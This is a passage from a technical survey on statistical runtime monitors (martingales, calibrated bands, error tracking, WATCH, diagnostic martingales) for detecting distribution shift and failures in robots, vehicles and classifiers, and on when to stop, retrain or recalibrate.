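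Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than limits directly on the verifier's scores. On one dataset, stopping bad runs early kept up to 90 per cent of the agent's original accuracy while using 80 per cent of the tokens. The experiments used only language-model agents, but the method could also be used on robot episodes if the engineer has enough labelled failures to train the classifier.

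As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a martingale monitor on a vision-language-action policy. Recent monitors for these policies still use calibrated limits. *FailureSpot* (2026) adopts SAFE's band, *SAFECAST* (2026) adds altured images and instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data, and *OGAM* (2026) sets a 5 per cent target for false stops. The closest work on betting methods addresses other problems. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses an e-process to monitor learned functions meant to certify a control system's safety, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to compare robot policies over repeated trials. The case for using betting methods on manipulation episodes therefore rests on theory and on results from other machines, such as the taxiing aircraft.

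### Running both

An engineer can use the same score to run a band within each episode and a martingale across episodes. The band can stop the arm at once, but *RESCUE* (2026) points out that whether stopping helps is a separate question. At the end of each episode, the monitor records the largest scaled deviation from the band's mean, ranks it among those of earlier episodes, and bets on the resulting p-value.

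The engineer should choose the martingale's reference episodes more carefully than the band's, leaving out those used to build the band because their deviations tend to be smaller. The reference episodes should include ordinary failures in their usual proportion, because otherwise a policy that normally fails one time in ten would seem to have changed. If the band stops episodes early, the engineer should also cut off each reference episode where it first crosses the band, since a stopped episode has less time to reach a high score.

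The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the alarms do. If a band alarm only pauses the arm and a martingale alarm calls a technician, each can have its own limit. A band with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per episode would cause about 10 unnecessary pauses in 200 successful episodes. A martingale threshold of 20 would keep the chance of ever calling the technician without cause to at most 5 per cent.

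If two monitors can trigger the same emergency stop within an episode, they have to share one false-stop allowance, whether they use the same score or different ones. If the allowance is 5 per cent and the monitors are a band on the raw score and a limit on accumulated evidence, as in *E-valuator*, each can have 2.5 per cent. An ordinary calibrated limit then needs at least 39 successful episodes instead of 19, and both monitors can use the same ones. If the accumulated evidence is an exact martingale, its threshold rises from 20 to 40. The minimum delay then grows from five observations to six if each bet can at most double the wealth, and from eight to ten if each bet can multiply it by at most 1.5.

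The split can be unequal. For a robot whose failures are mostly drops, the band could get 4 per cent and the accumulated evidence 1 per cent. For one whose grip weakens gradually, the opposite split would be better. The engineer should choose the split from recorded failures before the final test.

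## Responding to an alarm: whether the change does harm, what caused it and what to do

A martingale alarm means that the data have changed, not that the machine is about to fail. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small neural network controller to keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart near the centre of its track, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the motion differed greatly from the training data, yet the controller kept the pole up. Changes in mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity made the controller perform worse. A monitor that only compares the motion with the training data cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

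### Tracking errors instead of unfamiliar data

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated harmless and harmful changes with a classifier for two overlapping classes. The classifier was optimal when 25 per cent of examples belonged to class 1, with an error rate of about 12.7 per cent. It made more mistakes on class 1, so its error rate rose with that class's share. In one test, the share drifted from 10 to 45 per cent, which raised the error rate from about 9 to 18 per cent, and they counted this as harmless. In another, which they counted as harmful, the share drifted from 50 to 85 per cent and the error rate rose from about 19 to 29 per cent.

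Conformal test martingales behaved similarly in both tests and often missed the drift, even though their scores used the true labels. They detected a change consistently only when the share rose in steps of 20 percentage points, from 10 to 90 per cent. The martingales compared each stream with its own past, which did not include the original 12.7 per cent. Starting the comparison set with nominal scores would probably have helped, but the martingales' wealth would still not have measured how much accuracy the classifier had lost.

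Podkopaev and Ramdas instead track the error rate itself:

1. Before use, the engineer measures the model's error on labelled nominal data and computes an upper confidence bound $U$ for it.
2. As labels arrive during use, the monitor computes a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the current error, valid at all times at once.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the engineer is willing to tolerate.

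If each bound fails with probability at most 0.5 per cent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. With 1,000 labelled nominal examples, $U$ was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the classifier above would therefore raise an alarm once $L_t$ passed about 20 per cent. The method works for any bounded measure of error, such as the braking car's distance error capped at 20 metres.

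Image experiments show why an engineer should not judge harm by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on blurred, shifted and scribbled-over ones. Only the shifted digits consistently pushed the error past the tolerance, although they look the least damaged to a person. In a test with small colour photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

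One version of the method allows the data to keep drifting, but it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate rose to 30 per cent after 10,000 observations at 10 per cent, the average would take another 10,000 observations to reach 20 per cent. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this delay, but it controls only the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm.

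The method needs true labels for at least some observations. The labels may arrive late or in batches, which delays the alarm but does not invalidate the guarantee. For example, a braking car could calculate its earlier distances after it has stopped. But the labelled observations must be representative. If technicians label only the frames that look strange, the measured error will probably be too high.

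Some systems never receive labels. For these, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that builds on error tracking and estimates the missing labels. But the estimates have to stay reliable under the new conditions, where the original model may fail.

### WATCH: allowing for a shift in the inputs

WATCH tests whether the relation between input and outcome has stayed the same while the mix of inputs changes. It runs two martingales:

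1. The main martingale scores each labelled observation by the model's prediction error. At first it uses ordinary conformal p-values.
2. The input martingale ignores the labels and scores each input by its distance to the nearest stored one.
3. When the input martingale passes a set level, the monitor trains a classifier to tell earlier inputs from recent ones. The classifier's output gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become.
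4. The monitor uses these estimates to weight the p-values of the main martingale, and keeps updating them. It raises an alarm if the main martingale still reaches its threshold.

With scores $s_i$ and inputs $x_i$, the weighted p-value is

$$p = \sum_i w_i\left(\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_{\text{new}}\} + \theta\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_{\text{new}}\}\right), \qquad w_i \propto \frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the densities of the inputs before and after the shift, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The sum includes the new observation, and the weights add up to 1.

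Suppose a calibration set has 80 frames from light rain and 20 from heavy rain, and a wet season makes the two equally common. To match the new mix, each heavy-rain calibration frame gets a weight of 2.5 and each light-rain frame a weight of 0.625. A new frame has a distance error of 1 metre. Ten of the heavy-rain calibration frames have larger errors, and none of the light-rain frames do. Ignoring the new frame's own small weight, the ordinary p-value is 0.10 and the weighted one is 0.25. With the weighting, a long series of such frames no longer looks suspicious. If errors in heavy rain grow larger than they were in the calibration set, the weighted p-values still become small.

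Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild shift in inputs | More young adults, whom the training data cover well |
| High | High | Severe shift in inputs | Much older patients than in the training data |
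| Low | High | Changed relation between input and outcome | A new microbe that is especially severe in children |

The diagnosis can be wrong. Both martingales also grow if the inputs and the relation change together. If the input martingale reacts slowly, the main one may raise its alarm first, making a shift in the inputs look like a change in the relation. The false-alarm bound does not limit the probability of misdiagnosis.

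In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of patients towards younger and better educated people after 500 observations. The model's prediction intervals, which should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, then contained it more often than before. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On photographs with mild, moderate and more severe changes in brightness, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm even for the mild change, while the weighted one did so only for the most severe.

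The tests of harmful changes used three datasets in which the relation between input and outcome had been altered. The table shows the average number of observations between the change and the alarm. The first two monitors limit the false-alarm probability to 1 per cent, and the last two guarantee an average run length of 20,000. Error tracking here means monitoring how often the prediction interval misses the true value.

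| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Error tracking | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Error tracking, new test at each observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales have an advantage because they use the size of every error, while error tracking uses only whether the interval missed. Weighted martingales were about as fast as ordinary ones here. Starting a new error-tracking test at each observation nearly eliminated the martingales' advantage on two datasets, but it took 82 to 216 seconds of computing per run, compared with less than one second for Shiryaev–Roberts.

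The monitor's alarms depend on how well the weights are estimated. In a simulated example, the earlier and later inputs could not be separated by a straight line. The monitor raised an alarm when a logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries, estimated the weights badly, but not when a neural network estimated them. An alarm therefore means that either the relation has changed or the weights are wrong. When an input is so unfamiliar that its own weight dominates the p-value, the software makes the p-value smaller so that the alarm comes sooner.

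The guarantee is also approximate in practice. Once the weighting starts, the monitor keeps its calibration set fixed, so all later p-values share that set's sampling error. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the bound then requires a calibration set large enough to match the true distribution of scores. The main martingale also needs labels, so in a car or robot only the input martingale can react immediately.

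### Finding the cause with several martingales

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, look for the cause of an alarm without using labels. They run several copies of the recency-prediction monitor of Luo and colleagues, each on a different part of the system. For the taxiing aircraft, one copy receives the camera images and another receives the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline. A worn camera should mainly change the images, whereas a new airport also changes the aircraft's path.

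In the flight simulator, the image monitor detected added camera noise after an average of 15 observations, and the path monitor detected a new airport after 22. Conformal test martingales took 38 and 63 observations, respectively. None of the monitors raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a change. Hindy and colleagues then measured how well different repairs restored the vision system. The table gives the system's mean squared error, which was 0.17 before the change.

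| Change | No repair | Retrain on all data equally | Repair meant for the other fault | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The correct repair is a new camera for the camera noise (first row) and retraining with more weight on recent data for the new airport (second row). A new camera was almost useless at the new airport. Retraining roughly halved the error from camera noise, so an engineer who looked only for some improvement might accept it and leave the faulty camera in place.

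In a simulation of 1,000 observations, changes arrived at random, about once every 100 observations. There were no crashes when repairs were made after an alarm. When every repair was carried out at fixed intervals of 100 observations, there were 5.6 crashes on average, and at intervals of 50 there were still 3.8. A change soon after scheduled maintenance could cause a crash within 45 observations, well before the next maintenance but usually after a monitor would have raised an alarm.

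The order of the alarms is a better guide to the cause than which monitors eventually raise one. Camera noise also distorts the estimated path, so the path monitor raised an alarm about 11 observations after the image monitor did. With a third monitor for brightness, the correct monitor raised the first alarm in every noise and new-airport trial, but in only 89 per cent of brightness trials. An engineer who checks the monitors weekly may find all of them above their thresholds and learn little about the cause, unless the software records the time of each alarm.

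On the robot that floats over a granite table, the method detected image noise after 23 observations and a new starting position after 18, compared with 32 and 58 for conformal martingales. The noise was added digitally, so the test does not show how well the method detects a scratched or dirty lens.

### Deciding whether to retrain

In their test with white wines followed by red ones, Vovk and colleagues also compared monitors for several models that predict quality ratings from chemical measurements. All the models were trained on white wines and predicted less accurately on red ones. The table shows the median number of red wines it took for the wealth to reach 100, for four kinds of model and two scores.

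| Model | Signed prediction error | Size of the error only |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines, and its monitor raised an alarm the soonest. Ignoring the sign of the error made every monitor slower, probably because the errors moved mostly in one direction.

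A score that measured only the distance to the nearest training wine, without using the ratings, needed only 29 wines to detect the change. But it would have reacted the same way if the model had predicted the red wines' ratings perfectly. Vovk and colleagues prefer scores based on prediction errors for deciding whether to retrain, since a model that still predicts well on the new inputs does not need retraining. An input score is more useful as an early warning before the labels arrive.

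Two proposed retraining schedules each use three martingales, based on different splits of the training data. Under the variable schedule, the engineer retrains when two of the three martingales reach 100, or when two Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach the number of observations the model is intended to last, such as one million. Under the fixed schedule, the engineer sets the retraining date in advance and brings it forward only if two martingales reach 100 or two CUSUM statistics reach 400,000.

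Requiring two alarms instead of one halves the bound on the probability of a false alarm. Each of the three martingales reaches 100 with a probability of at most 1 per cent, so the expected number that do so is at most 0.03, and the probability that at least two do is at most 1.5 per cent. The same argument gives a bound of 1.5 per cent for CUSUM over one million observations, so the bound for both methods together is 3 per cent.

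The engineer must also choose the data for retraining. Vovk and colleagues suggested, but did not test, running a martingale backwards from the newest observation until it detects a change, then training on the data from after that point.

### Predicting danger and acting in time

A car that is about to hit something cannot wait for labels or a diagnosis. Lin and colleagues argue for predicting the danger directly. In the pole example, their safety measure over the next 20 steps is

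$$\rho = \min_{t \le t' \le t+19} \min\left(12 - |\text{angle}_{t'}|,\; 2.4 - |\text{position}_{t'}|\right).$$

If the pole's largest predicted angle is 9 degrees and the cart's largest predicted distance from the centre is 1 unit, ρ is 1.4, the smaller of 3 and 1.4. A negative ρ means a predicted violation. Unfamiliar data alone do not trigger this alarm. The error margin around the forecast can become very wide under new conditions, so the monitor also learns new predictors while it runs.

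The method assumes that the monitor knows the machine's state and all obstacles without error. This assumption failed for the braking car in heavy rain, so a safety forecast based on its estimated distance would also have been wrong. Such a car needs either a second sensor for the forecast or an input monitor to check whether the distance estimate is still reliable.

Even a correct alarm can come too late. *RESCUE* (October 2026) measured this for robot arms by restoring a simulator to saved moments of an episode and restarting it many times. A moment counts as recoverable if the restarted robot has an estimated chance of at least 50 per cent of finishing the task. In the main test with a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, 66 episodes failed. Only 14 of these had any recoverable moment if the policy simply continued, but 33 did if the arm paused, released its object where necessary and drew back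 before trying again.

With this scripted recovery, the last recoverable moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A simple monitor that counted the time since the arm's last noticeable movement detected 88 per cent of the failures, but at step 133 on average. For one deliberately weakened policy, the recovery script was worse than continuing, and reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

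*RESCUE* also calculates how many false alarms are affordable if each alarm stops the arm and resets the task. Let $p$ be the share of episodes that fail, $d$ the share of failures detected, $G$ the saving from each detected failure and $C$ the cost of each false alarm. Stopping pays off only if the false-alarm rate among successful episodes is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,G}{C}.$$

For the monitor above, $p$ was 0.137, $d$ was 0.88, $G$ was 0.09 resets and $C$ was 1.24 resets, so the limit on the share of successful episodes stopped was about 1 per cent. The monitor stopped 7.25 per cent of them, and using it was worse overall than never intervening. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3 per cent. A threshold band that stops 5 per cent of successful episodes would therefore do more harm than good here, even if its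 guarantee held.

These limits depend on the assumption that failures only waste time. Every failed episode in the simulator ended at the time limit, and a reset took ten times as long as a typical successful episode. If each early stop also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the limit in the example would rise from 1 to about 11 per cent. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a full reset reduced the extra time by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not clearly make any monitor worthwhile for the two stronger policies. For the weakened policies, which failed more often, one monitor reduced the total time in three of six tests.

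### Choosing a response and restarting the monitor

The table summarizes these results. Recalibrating means collecting new reference data and setting new limits while keeping the same model, whereas retraining changes the model.

| Situation | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs have changed, but labelled errors have not risen | Continue | Recalibrate on data from the new conditions |
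| Inputs have changed, and labels have not arrived | Slow down | Label a random sample of recent data |
| The model's output is unreliable, and a person or backup controller can take over in time | Hand over | Look for the cause |
| A predicted collision is too close for a handover | Stop, if the machine can stop safely | Inspect the machine and the recordings |
| A sensor has degraded | Hand over or stop | Repair the sensor, then check it against the old reference data |
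| Errors have risen in a new environment, or the relation has changed | Hand over or limit use | Retrain, then recalibrate |

After an alarm, the engineer restarts the monitor with a wealth of 1. Each restart adds false-alarm risk, so ten successive monitors with a threshold of 100 could have a total risk of up to 10 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent however many restarts follow, the engineer can give the $k$-th monitor a threshold of $100\,k(k+1)$, which is 200 for the first, 600 for the second and 1,200 for the third. The individual risks are then at most $0.01/(k(k+1))$, and these add up to 1 per cent. The tenth monitor's threshold is 11,000. With a bet that gains 0.31 in log-wealth per observation, reaching it takes about 15 more observations than reaching 100.

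A monitor that limits the average run length can keep the same threshold after every restart. Prinster and colleagues describe a Shiryaev–Roberts version that counts only bets started since the last alarm.

The monitor needs new reference data after a real change, because the old scores no longer describe normal operation, and after retraining, because the old scores come from a different model. Like the original reference set, the new one must exclude the training data. If the engineer ran a martingale backwards to select the training data, the safest reference data are those recorded after that search.

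After a false alarm, the engineer should either keep the unusual observations that caused it or record a completely new reference set. Those observations were nominal, and without them the reference set understates how much normal data varies. If an engineer removes the 50 highest of 1,000 reference scores, the probability that a new nominal observation exceeds all the remaining ones rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, which makes another false alarm much more likely.

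Recording a new set of reference scores takes time, and a monitor that restarts with only a few can miss even a large change. Until the set is big enough, the machine should run at reduced speed or under supervision.
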